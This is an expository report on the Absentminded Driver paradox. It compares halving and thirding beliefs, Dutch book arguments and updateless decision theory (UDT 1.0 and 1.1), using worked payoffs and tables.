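Suppose a roadside camera photographs the driver's car at every intersection. On 900 trips at p = 2/3, it takes 900 photographs at X and 600 at Y. If someone draws one of the 1,500 photographs at random, the chance that it shows X is 3/5. If someone instead draws a trip at random, and then one photograph from that trip, the chance is different. 300 trips have only a photograph of X, and the other 600 have one of each intersection, so the chance of X is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. Thirding treats the driver's present moment like a photograph drawn from the whole pile, so alpha is 3/5, while halving treats it like a photograph drawn from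 a randomly chosen trip, so alpha is 2/3.

The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Halvers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders think she should give it 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads. A driver who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to exit is in much the same position, and exiting at X corresponds to heads. His alpha is 2/3 if he is a thirder and 3/4 if he is a halver.

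Schwarz shows in *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* that, for a fair coin, neither halvers nor thirders can match the known chances in every case. This matters because halvers often argue that a person's beliefs about a coin should match its known chances. A halver gives probability 1/2 to the toss at X sending the driver on, but only 3/8 to the present toss sending him on. A thirder gives 1/2 to the present toss and 2/3 to the toss at X. If the present toss sends the driver on, the toss at X must have done so too, but the reverse fails if he is at Y and about to exit. The two probabilities therefore have to differ, so at most one can match the coin's chance of 1/2.

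The argument over belief continues. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) tries to settle it in favour of thirding with an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream each day. For the driver, what each belief leads him to do is more pressing.

### What a halver should expect of his coin

At p = 2/3, a halver gives every trip equal weight and splits the weight of a long trip equally between its two intersections. Of the 900 trips, the 300 that end at the first exit count entirely towards X. The 600 that reach Y count as 300 towards X and 300 towards Y. So if he is at X, he is as likely to exit as to continue, although his coin favours continuing by two to one. For a halver, being at X is evidence that the trip is short, and therefore that the coin he has not yet tossed will land on exit. In general, his probability of continuing, given that he is at X, is p/(2 - p) rather than p.

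It is easy to miss this. A careless halver with logical control takes the formula from the original review, alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1 - alpha)(4 - 3p), and puts in alpha = 1 - p/2. This gives

6p - 6.5p^2 + 1.5p^3

which is highest at about p = 0.577. His mistake is to use halving for where he is and the coin's stated chance for what happens next. At p = 2/3, this gives a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 to the trip ending at the first exit, when halving is supposed to leave it at 1/3.

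Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, corrects the calculation. With probability 1 - p, the driver is at X and about to exit, which pays 0. With probability p/2 he is at X and about to continue, and with probability p/2 he is already at Y. His expected payoff is 4 - 3p if he is at Y or about to go there, so the total is

p(4 - 3p) = 4p - 3p^2

This equals the plan's ex ante value for every p, so on the road a halver ranks all the coins as he did in the bar. Schwarz concludes that the paradox arises only for thirders.

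That is right for a halver whose choice sets p at both intersections, but the result doesn't depend on alpha. The halver could split the weight of a long trip nine to one between X and Y and still get 4p - 3p^2. The payoff depends only on how the trip ends, and a halver gives each ending the same probability as in the bar.

The draft's argument against Aumann, Hart and Perry is less convincing. It claims that no plan passes their test if the first exit pays 1, as the motel does. But p = 1/2 passes, because exiting and continuing are then both worth 2 to a thirder. It is also the best plan to make at the bar.

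*Rational updating at the crossroads*, by Milano and Perea, summarises a fuller analysis that Schwarz published in 2015. In that analysis, the best coin for an evidential driver depends on whether he halves or thirds. Without a coin, the evidential driver continues. A causal driver without a coin may end up undecided, with a probability of continuing of 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether he assumes that he would do the same thing at both intersections.

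### Each belief with each kind of control

A halver who controls only his present act does not get p = 2/3. Suppose he expects to continue with probability p at the other intersection. Exiting pays 4 if he is at Y, which has probability p/2, so it is worth 2p. Continuing is worth

(1 - p/2)(4 - 3p) + p/2 = 4 - 4.5p + 1.5p^2

A halver expects the same payoff from exiting as from continuing when his plan is to continue with probability p of about 0.743. He thinks he is less likely to be at Y, where exiting is better, than a thirder with the same plan would, so he is indifferent only if his plan takes him to Y more often than the thirder's does.

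The following table shows the result of each belief rule. In the two rows where the choice settles "this act and any later one", the driver holds alpha fixed while he compares plans, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's review.

| Belief rule | What the choice settles | Resulting p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This act only | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Halving | This act only | 0.743 | 1.316 |
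| Thirding | This act and any later one | 4/9 | 1.185 |
| Halving, careless | This act and any later one | 1/2 | 1.250 |
| Thirding | Both intersections | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Halving, careless | Both intersections | 0.577 | 1.309 |
| Halving, by outcome | Both intersections | 2/3 | 1.333 |

Thirding produces both the best and the worst plan in the table, and halving does well or badly depending on the decision theory it is paired with. The driver therefore cannot use his payoff to tell which belief is right unless he has already settled whether his choice at one intersection also determines what he does at the other.

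The causal halver may also have reason to abandon 0.743. At that value, exiting for certain and continuing for certain are each worth about 1.49 to him. If he trusts the coin's stated chance, tossing it is also worth 1.49, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. But a careful halver thinks a coin tossed at X is less likely to make him continue than its weighting suggests. Tossing it is then worth only 1.32, so he would rather exit or continue without tossing it.

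In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz finds the same problem on a simpler road, where getting home is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. The best plan is to toss a fair coin at each intersection, which has an expected value of 1/4. But once a causal halver has decided to do this, continuing for certain looks better. The post gives the value of continuing as 1/2, but its formula yields 3/8. If he then decides to continue for certain, he expects never to get home and wants to change his decision again. Whatever coin he picks, he prefers not to use it, so randomising does not give him a stable decision, although it does give a causal thirder one.

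### What the drive is worth on the road

At p = 2/3, a thirder values the drive at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an intersection, although he has kept to his plan and knew he would get there. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, attribute the problem to calculating an expected value in the middle of play, which they claim is not well defined when two points on one path lie in the same information set. For the driver, "expected payoff" could mean the average per trip or the average per visit, and the term alone does not determine which he should use. A halver who calculates by outcome gets 4/3 both in the bar and at an intersection.

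Forgetting can shift probabilities even without absentmindedness. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann and colleagues, gives a second example, in which a passenger never meets the same information set twice on one trip. The probability of reaching a particular destination is still 1/3 at the start, but it is certain to become 1/2 later, because the passenger is sure to reach at least one of two information sets where it is 1/2. A ticket that pays 100 dollars at that destination is therefore worth 33.33 dollars at the start and 50 dollars at either of those information sets.

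Aumann and colleagues use an absent-minded passenger to test beliefs with bets. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and a ticket pays 100 dollars if the car reaches the end of the road. If the passenger buys one ticket at every intersection, he breaks even at 33.33 dollars a ticket. A thirder who judges the present ticket alone also values it at 33.33 dollars. Aumann and colleagues infer that the probability of being at X must be 2/3, which is the value thirding gives for this car.

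The inference depends on the passenger judging each ticket alone. Suppose instead he assumes that if he buys now, he also buys at any other intersection on the trip. A halver thinks the trip is equally likely to meet one intersection or two, so he expects to buy 1.5 tickets. He has a 1/4 chance of collecting 200 dollars on two winning tickets, so he expects to collect 50 dollars and breaks even at 33.33 dollars a ticket. A thirder expects to buy 5/3 tickets and collect 66.67 dollars, so he would pay at most 40 dollars a ticket.

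| Belief rule | What the passenger counts | Highest price he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This ticket only | $33.33 |
| Halving | This ticket only | $25 |
| Thirding | A ticket at every intersection | $40 |
| Halving | A ticket at every intersection | $33.33 |

A halver who counts only the present ticket turns it down at 30 dollars and misses an average profit of 5 dollars a trip. A thirder who counts both tickets buys them at 38 dollars and loses an average of 7 dollars a trip. The passenger has to count each of the two purchases on a long trip once. The thirder's probability already gives a long trip double weight, so if he also doubles the stakes, he counts the second purchase twice. The halver who considers only the present ticket leaves the second purchase out.

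So the passenger's bets don't reveal his alpha, because a causal thirder and an evidential halver have different beliefs about where they are but accept the same bets.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Philosophers have tried to settle the question with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein had already used a money pump argument against halvers. The best-known Dutch book against halvers is Hitchcock's (2004), which Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) presents for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

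The betting argument carries over to the passenger. In the bar, a bookie sells him a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the car gets past X. At each intersection the car reaches, the bookie sells him another bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the trip ends at X. If the trip ends at X, the passenger loses 15 on the bar bet and gains 10 on the road bet. If the car gets past X, he gains 15 on the bar bet and loses 10 on each of two road bets. Either way he loses 5 overall. A halver who judges each bet alone considers them all fair, and the bookie can make them slightly favourable to be sure of a sale. A causal thirder refuses the road bets because, once on the road, he gives only a 1/3 probability to the trip ending at X.

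Draper and Pust replied in 2008 that an evidential halver refuses them too. If he buys at this intersection, he expects to buy at the other one as well, so he is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 20.

They also proposed a different Dutch book, in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her a bet. This works against many halvers under either decision theory, because they raise their probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when they hear the news. Similarly, a halver driver with p = 2/3 who learns that he is at X then expects his coin to send him on only half the time, even though it is weighted two to one in favor of continuing. "Double halvers" avoid this Dutch book by keeping heads at 1/2 even after they learn the day. They can still use the calculation by outcome, which needs only the probabilities of the endings.

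In 2010 Briggs proved a more general result. As Conitzer explains it, causal thirders and evidential halvers are both immune to Dutch books as long as Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Suppose that Beauty wakes N times if the coin lands a certain way. A thirder multiplies the probability of that outcome by N, and an evidential halver multiplies the stakes by N, so they get the same totals when they multiply probability by stakes, as the two passengers did with their tickets.

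This leaves the causal halver open to losing money. *The Absentminded Driver* argued for halving, and *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a post on Schwarz's blog, defends the halver who loses money. It compares Beauty to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Each player does better by betting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither bet. The post argues that betting is rational, even though Beauty ends up 5 dollars down, because she can only control what she does now. A commenter replies that Beauty really is losing money, and asks how a rational person could accept that.

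A causal thirder has no more control than a causal halver but turns down the losing bet, so a lack of control cannot fully explain the halver's loss. The bet costs 40 dollars and pays 100 on heads, so a thirder values it at 33.33 dollars and a halver at 50. Defenders of the causal halver therefore have to say that the thirder avoids the loss because of a false belief.

### When false beliefs pay

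That reply is more plausible than it sounds, because false beliefs sometimes do lead to better outcomes. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives an example in which nobody disputes the probabilities. Beauty wakes on three days, cannot tell them apart, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she is sure that her other two presses match. Then pressing Right now earns her 100 dollars more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses on the other days. If she follows causal decision theory, she therefore presses Right every day and gets 100 dollars, although pressing Left every day would have paid 200.

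Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. Heads leads to the game just described, and tails leads to one in which Beauty gets 100 dollars each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her probability of heads should be 99 percent, and she should still press Right. If she instead gave heads a probability of 1 percent, she would press Left and earn more on average, but that would not make her belief correct.

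Conitzer removes the coordination problem by considering only additive games, in which no act changes how often Beauty will wake or what she will know, and the effect of one act on her total payoff does not depend on her other acts. He proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest possible ex ante value in such games, while a causal halver sometimes does not. The passenger's tickets are an additive game. Conitzer's result is good evidence for thirding if one accepts causal decision theory, though he does not think it necessarily settles what Beauty should believe.

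The driver's own game is not additive, because exiting at X removes the choice at Y. A driver who combines thirding with causal control still approves the best plan in this game, but on the road with two bad exits he also approves always exiting.

An evidential halver can also settle on a plan that isn't the best, though in a different kind of problem. Tewolde and colleagues, who build on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), define the evidential agent's test for one information set at a time. The agent supposes that a change applies wherever it has the same information, but not elsewhere. For example, an agent acts on Monday and Tuesday and always knows the day, but by Tuesday it has forgotten what it did on Monday. It gets 2 for pressing B on both days, 1 for pressing A on both days, and 0 for anything else. Pressing A on both days passes the test, because a change on one day alone would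 reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Tewolde and colleagues note that the evidential and causal tests coincide when there is no absentmindedness, so a causal thirder can also settle on pressing A here. The best plan passes both tests in every game they consider, but a plan can pass either test without being the best.

### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's result requires Beauty to have the same information at each awakening. Conitzer drops that condition in his Dutch book against evidential decision theorists. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

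When Beauty wakes in a white room, it is either Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Conitzer expects both halvers and thirders to give each possibility a probability of 1/3, because every possible course of the experiment has two awakenings and each of these three courses includes one white room.

Before the experiment, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, the bookie offers her another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she buys every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

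A causal Beauty in a white room values the later bet at 2/3 × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it. An evidential Beauty reasons that colour makes no difference to the decision, so if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one. If she buys, she has a 2/3 chance of buying twice and gaining 18, and a 1/3 chance of buying once and losing 24. Her expected gain is 4, so she buys.

She mistakenly counts what buying earns in black rooms but not everything it loses there. Since her room is white, she has ruled out the case in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, but the same reasoning would make her buy in that black room and lose 24. Before the experiment, she could have worked out that buying in every white and black room loses an average of 3.

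Beauty could avoid losing money by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless she has a special reason to think colour affects her decisions. In another version, two women with the same psychology and a joint account wake in separate rooms and lose money in the same way, so the result does not depend on memory loss.

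Halving by outcome with logical control is safe for the driver because the intersections look exactly alike. It would not be safe if they had billboards whose colours varied at random. A driver who updates on the colour he sees, but treats his choice as also settling what he does when he sees the other colour, can make Beauty's mistake. An agent with logical control that conditions on its observation in this way is as vulnerable to this mistake as an evidential agent.

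### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea reject attempts to recover p = 2/3. They think the driver learns something when he sees an intersection and should change his plan in response. They divide each possible trip into two equally likely periods, much like the two hours used earlier to justify thirding. Seeing an intersection rules out already being on the road to the disastrous area. The driver then chooses the p with the highest expected payoff given that he is at an intersection, which is p = 0.53.

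Milano and Perea support this with a theorem about bets on whether the driver ends up somewhere safe, meaning home or the motel. A bookie offers him one bet in the bar and another at each intersection. They prove that he avoids a sure loss exactly when his odds on a safe ending are twice as high at an intersection as in the bar. At p = 2/3, for instance, odds of 2 to 1 in the bar should become 4 to 1 at an intersection. Thirding gives these odds, because 900 trips include 1,500 visits to intersections, and 1,200 of those visits are on trips that end safely. They conclude that theirs is the only plan that is both optimal on the road and immune to a Dutch strategy, their term for a betting scheme that guarantees the driver a loss.

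The theorem supports thirding, but it doesn't favour 0.53 over 2/3 as the probability of continuing, because it holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and updates by thirding is just as safe. The figure of 0.53 comes from requiring the plan to be optimal on the road, and which plan is optimal there depends on whether the driver's choice settles what he does at one intersection or both.

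Milano and Perea treat the driver's choice of p and his bets differently here. When he chooses p, they assume that his choice applies at both intersections. When he considers a bet, they assume that he considers that bet alone, because he has no immediate control over what he does at the other intersection. If he also considered only his present act when choosing p, he would have no reason to move away from p = 2/3.

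If he instead assumed that his bets, like his probability of continuing, apply at both intersections, he would no longer be protected from a sure loss. Suppose that a driver who continues with probability 0.53 can take a bet at each intersection that wins 1 if he ends up safe and loses 3 if he doesn't. By thirding, his probability of a safe ending is about 0.69. If the trip is safe, he bets twice and wins 2, so his expected gain is about 0.46 and he accepts. In the bar, he also accepts a bet that loses 2.2 if he ends up safe and wins 2.8 if he doesn't, which has an expected gain of about 0.15. Together, the bets lose him 0.2 whether or not he ends up safe. A thirder who considered each bet alone would have refused the bet at the intersection.

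Milano and Perea acknowledge that their model can recover p = 2/3 if the driver takes the probability of already being on the road to the disastrous area and assigns it instead to being at X and about to exit. This is halving, and they reject it because it allows a Dutch strategy. But their Dutch strategy works on a halver who considers each bet alone. A halver whose choice of p applies at both intersections has reason to think of his bets in the same way, and then, by Draper and Pust's reply, the Dutch strategy fails against him.

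Milano and Perea also discuss whether the driver should commit himself in the bar to 2/3 or to 0.53. They find neither commitment satisfactory, because he would regret 2/3 when he reached an intersection, and 0.53 is irrational by the standards of the bar. They recommend 2/3 if he has to fix a plan in advance and cannot change it, and 0.53 if he is free to choose on the road. Over many trips, a driver with that freedom would therefore average about 0.06 less per trip than one without it. They defend this result by arguing that the driver is responding correctly to new evidence. However, the evidence doesn't favour any ending of the trip unless he first decides to count long trips twice.

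### Whether "I am at X" is an event

In standard probability theory, an event is a set of courses the world might take. "The driver reaches X" is an event with probability 1, and "the driver reaches Y" is an event with probability p. "I am at X" is not an event, because on any trip that gets past the first exit it is true for a while and then false. The driver's beliefs about the trip therefore don't determine its probability without a further rule for picking out the present moment.

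Grove and Halpern's objection to expected values in mid-play gives some support to this view, and dadadarren's forum post rejects self-locating probabilities altogether. Milano and Perea raise a related objection, that most earlier treatments use "first exit" and "second exit" as the driver's possible states. Judged from the bar, these are not alternatives, because a driver who reaches the second exit has also reached the first.

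Their division into periods fixes this, since each combination of a trip and a period is a definite possibility and no two combinations overlap. But it requires a probability for each period, and the driver's situation doesn't determine one. Milano and Perea make the two periods equally likely on every trip. They note that one could instead be certain of the first period on trips that end at the first exit, which leads back to p = 2/3. This second assumption is halving, so the old dispute remains, now over how likely each period is to be the present one on a given trip.

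They also offer a model in which the driver never needs alpha. In it, he may fail to notice an exit, in which case he drives past it and forgets it. Before setting out, he assigns probabilities to missing neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he plans to leave at the first exit he notices, he gets home if he misses only the first and ends up at the motel if he misses both. This plan beats always continuing if four times the probability of missing only the first exit, plus the probability of missing both, exceeds 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he has not missed both, but this doesn't change which plan is better, because both plans end at the motel if he misses both. This problem differs from Piccione and Rubinstein's, in which the driver notices every intersection but cannot tell which one it is.

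The passenger doesn't need alpha if he chooses a rule for buying tickets before the trip. He needs only the probability of each ending and the number of tickets he would hold there. But if he has to price a single ticket at an intersection, taking his other purchase as given, he needs a probability that the ticket will win, and only thirding gives him the break-even price.

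## How does updateless decision theory solve the problem without asking where the driver is?

A passenger who chooses a rule for buying tickets before the trip does not need alpha. An agent that follows updateless decision theory makes every decision this way, even if it only starts thinking when it is already on the road. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, before the theory had its name.

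### The world as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision procedure, S, that takes as input a string containing all of the agent's memories and sensory data and outputs the agent's decision. The world is a larger program that calls S at certain points and continues according to what S returns. To compare two outputs, the agent works out how the world program would run if S returned each of them for the input it has received.

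If the world program calls S twice with the same input, both calls return the same output, so the agent has logical control over both. Dai extends this control to any procedure that always returns the same output as S, even if its code is different.

The agent may be unable to work out exactly how the world program would run. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns a probability to each possible history of the world for each output S might return. Nobody knew how to build such a subroutine, and Dai simply assumed that the agent had one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of an output as a sum over all histories E:

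value of output = sum of M(input, output, E) × U(E)

M is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to the history, and U is the history's utility. The agent returns the output with the highest value.

The sum can include histories that the agent's observations have already ruled out. An agent that updates would set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest, but Dai's agent does not. It can often ignore these histories anyway, because a history that never calls S with the current input, and does not depend on the output in any other way, adds the same amount to the value of every output.

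Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that this often gives the same answer as updating. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first two balls are red. An agent that updates sees that three of the eight remaining balls are red and answers 3/8. An updateless agent averages its score over every possible order of the ten balls, but its output for the input "red, red" affects its score only in orders that begin with two red balls. The third ball is red in three-eighths of those, so 3/8 gives the best average score.

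The answers differ when the output also affects histories in which the agent never receives the input. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posed earlier that year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. An agent that starts with 100 dollars ends up with an average of 5,050 dollars if S returns "pay" and 100 dollars if it returns "refuse", so the updateless agent pays.

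Nobody predicts the driver. His output matters in two places because the world program calls S at both intersections.

### The driver's program

Dai's post on the driver writes the road as a short program. It takes two random strings, i and j, and gives one to each call of S:

- If S(i) returns EXIT, the payoff is 0.
- Otherwise, if S(j) returns EXIT, the payoff is 4.
- Otherwise, the payoff is 1.

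The first call to S happens at X and the second at Y, but nothing in S's input shows which call it is. The strings replace the driver's coin. S always returns the same output for the same input, so without them it would do the same thing at both intersections. The two strings are independent, like the driver's separate coin tosses at the two intersections.

Suppose each string is the roll of a die. There are 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, and S has to return EXIT on some number of faces:

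| Faces that return EXIT | Pairs ending at the first exit | Pairs ending at home | Pairs ending at the motel | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is highest when two of the six faces return EXIT. In Dai's solution, S does this calculation for all possible strings, finds that it should return EXIT on a third of them, and does so. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3. (Strings of binary digits don't divide exactly into thirds, but this hardly matters. With three digits there are eight strings, and returning EXIT on three of them is worth 1.328, only 0.005 less than the best plan.)

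For a driver without a coin, Dai removes i and j from the program. S then returns the same act at both calls, so the line that pays 4 never takes effect, and the best it can return is CONTINUE.

The driver does better with the random strings. One commenter took this as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that making a randomised algorithm deterministic can always improve it. The claim fails here because S cannot distinguish between its two calls.

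### Choosing p before calculating alpha

The driver's program calculates one payoff each time it runs, whether it calls S once or twice. An agent that averages over runs therefore counts each trip once and avoids the double counting that leads to p = 0.53.

Another commenter on Dai's post concluded that the driver must choose p before calculating alpha, because alpha depends on p. Whether he is a thirder or a halver, the alpha he calculates gives him no reason to change p, because he didn't use alpha to choose it.

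An updateless driver's plan and act agree because he would do the same calculation, with the same numbers, in the bar, at X or at Y. Aumann and colleagues proposed a different way of making them agree. Arbital notes that supporters of logical control find it strange that the driver should need different reasoning on the road to arrive at the best policy. They count simplicity in favour of their approach, though not as the only thing that matters.

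### Dai's comparison with action-optimality

Dai counts three properties of Aumann, Hart and Perry's test as drawbacks. The test is more complicated than planning from START, plans that are not the best can pass it, and no plan passes it if the driver has no coin.

Dai also observes that the two methods share their first-order necessary conditions but have different sufficient conditions. Both reject any randomised plan unless the slope of the ex ante value is zero there. Aumann, Hart and Perry's method accepts every randomised plan that meets this condition, even one that minimises the ex ante value, as p = 1/4 does on the road with two bad exits.

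Besides the missing probability of being at X and Aumann's background in game theory, Dai offers four guesses about why Aumann, Hart and Perry did not simply have the driver recompute the best plan:

- The solution is too simple and obvious to publish.
- They wanted to know what is rational for human beings, and the solution seemed too alien for people to accept or put into practice.
- They were not thinking of an AI, which can modify itself to use any decision theory it wants.
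- They were trying to solve one case of time inconsistency, and did not have all the other known puzzles in front of them.

The last guess explains the most. In the standard problem, both methods give p = 2/3, so someone who studies only that problem has little reason to prefer Dai's. The choice matters more to someone who wants a single procedure that also handles counterfactual mugging, where an agent that judges its present act by its effects will never pay.

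The first guess is less plausible, since Aumann, Hart and Perry have the driver choose the best plan while still in the bar. They differ from Dai over whether the driver needs a further reason to carry it out on the road. Dai does not treat their approach as foolish, and thinks many forum readers were probably not fully convinced by updateless theory either, for some of the same reasons.

### Two ideas in one theory

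*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces updateless theory to two separate ideas, policy selection and logical control. In policy selection, the agent ranks whole rules without first conditioning on what it has observed.

A blackmail story separates ordinary causal decision theory from a version that ranks policies by their causal effects. A researcher can predict what a wealthy trading program will do by reading its code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the program seems sure to pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows ordinary causal decision theory pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. A program that ranks policies by their causal effects refuses, because a policy of refusing causes the researcher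 not to release the virus.

In a second version, the researcher bases the prediction on an old copy of the program's original code. The program cannot causally affect what that copy would do, so policy selection with causal control still recommends paying. The program needs logical control to refuse.

Solving the driver's problem requires only the first idea. No one else's actions depend on an earlier copy of him, and his choice of p at START causes what he does at X and at Y. An agent that ranks policies by their causal effects from START therefore calculates an expected payoff of 4p - 3p^2 and chooses p = 2/3. Logical control alone is not enough, because a driver who combines it with thirding and maximises his payoff per visit chooses 0.53.

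Soares and Fallenstein also say that the trading program acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. To do this, the program has to disregard information it has. The driver cannot tell his two situations apart, which may be why an updateless answer seems less strange in his case.

### From one output to a whole rule

Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses only the output for the input it has received. In February 2010, Dai described a problem in which this goes wrong. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

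Copy 1 has to work out what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then choosing B would likewise imply that copy 2 chooses B, and both letters appear to be worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both letters appear to be worth 10 dollars, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A. *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (riceissa, 2019) includes a table of cases that separate the theories, which lists UDT 1.0 as having both copies choose A and get nothing.

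In UDT 1.1, the agent puts its input aside and ranks whole rules. In McAllister's notation, the value of a rule f is

value of f = sum of M(f, E) × U(E)

The input does not appear in this formula. The agent finds the best rule f and only then looks up the output f gives for its input. In the copying problem, two rules are tied for best: "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" and the reverse. Both copies do exactly the same calculation, so they break the tie in the same way. They then apply the same rule to different numbers and choose different letters.

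riceissa matches the act-based form of functional decision theory to UDT 1.0 and the policy form, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, to UDT 1.1. In the policy form, the agent chooses a whole rule as the output of its decision procedure, then applies that rule to what it has observed. riceissa later suggested that the procedure doesn't need the observation until this last step.

The two families still differ in how the agent works out what would follow from an output. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph of what depends on what. In comments on riceissa's post, Dai prefers to have the agent condition on a statement such as "this source code outputs this policy", using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. Dai finds this simpler and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs, but also sees unsolved problems with conditioning. Both methods give the driver an expected payoff of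 4p - 3p^2, because both make his behaviour at X and Y follow from one output.

The original driver problem does not distinguish UDT 1.0 from UDT 1.1 either. The driver has only one possible observation, so if his output is a probability of continuing, ranking outputs is the same as ranking rules.

This is slightly harder to see in Dai's program, because the random string is part of the input. Suppose the driver rolls a 4. Read literally, UDT 1.0 chooses an act for the roll of 4 alone. Two of the six faces should return EXIT, but nothing about a 4 shows whether it should be one of them. In Dai's solution, S chooses the acts for all six faces together, so it already chooses a rule, as in UDT 1.1. The difficulty disappears if S returns a 2/3 probability of continuing and the driver rolls the die afterwards.

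### A road with coloured signs

The two versions can lead to different choices on the highway if the driver has two possible observations. The following example was invented for this report. The payoffs are the usual ones, but one intersection has a red sign and the other a green one, and a fair coin determines which colour comes first. The driver can see the sign in front of him but forgets any sign he has passed. He knows all this before he sets out.

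Let q be the probability that he continues at red and p the probability that he continues at green. If red comes first, the trip is worth q(4 - 3p), and if green comes first, it is worth p(4 - 3q). The ex ante value is the average:

(4q + 4p - 6pq)/2

This is the same formula as for Gilboa's two agents, who could earn 2 by behaving differently from each other. Here the driver can use the colour of the sign to determine which agent's part to play.

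| Rule | Payoff if red is first | Payoff if green is first | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue at both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at both | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Continue at red, exit at green | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Exit at red, continue at green | 0 | 4 | 2 |

No rule is worth more than 2. With either of the last two rules, the driver gets home on half his trips and reaches the disastrous area on the other half. He does better than on the usual road even though each colour is equally likely to be at X. The signs help because they always differ, so he can act differently at the two intersections. In Dai's program, the signs would be a pair of random strings that are never the same.

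A driver who follows UDT 1.1 compares the rules and finds that two tie for best, each worth 2. He can break the tie by any fixed convention. If he takes the first in alphabetical order, for example, he continues at red and exits at green. He doesn't use the colour he sees to choose the rule, so he chooses the same one at either sign.

### How an act-by-act driver can miss the better rule

A driver who follows UDT 1.0 and sees a red sign has to choose only q. To evaluate each q, he needs some belief about what his procedure returns at green.

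Suppose he treats his behaviour at green as fixed and expects to continue there with probability 2/3. The ex ante value is then 2q + 4/3 - 2q, which is 4/3 whatever q he chooses, so he has no reason to use anything other than 2/3 at red. The same reasoning applies at green. He can therefore settle on 2/3 at both signs and earn 4/3, even though he judges his acts from START and makes no arithmetic mistake.

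*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on the two versions, explains this failure by comparing the agent in each situation to a separate player, where all the players share the same payoffs. An agent that considers changing only its present act behaves like one of these players, and the players' acts can be in equilibrium without being the best combination.

He might instead assume that his procedure returns the same output at both signs, since the colours don't affect the payoffs. Then p equals q, and the value is again 4p - 3p^2. He chooses p = 2/3 and earns 4/3, as he would without the signs. If he has no coin, he continues at both and earns 1.

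It does not reliably help him to assume that his procedure does the opposite at green. Continuing and exiting at red then both seem to be worth 2. If he breaks the tie by continuing, and does the same when he sees green, he continues at both signs and earns 1. This is what happened to Dai's two copies.

An act-by-act driver can still arrive at the better rule. If he expects to exit at green, his best act at red is to continue, and if he expects to continue at red, his best act at green is to exit. "Continue at red, exit at green" therefore passes his test too. But UDT 1.0 doesn't specify what he should expect of himself at the other sign. It leaves this to the mathematical intuition, which Dai never spelled out.

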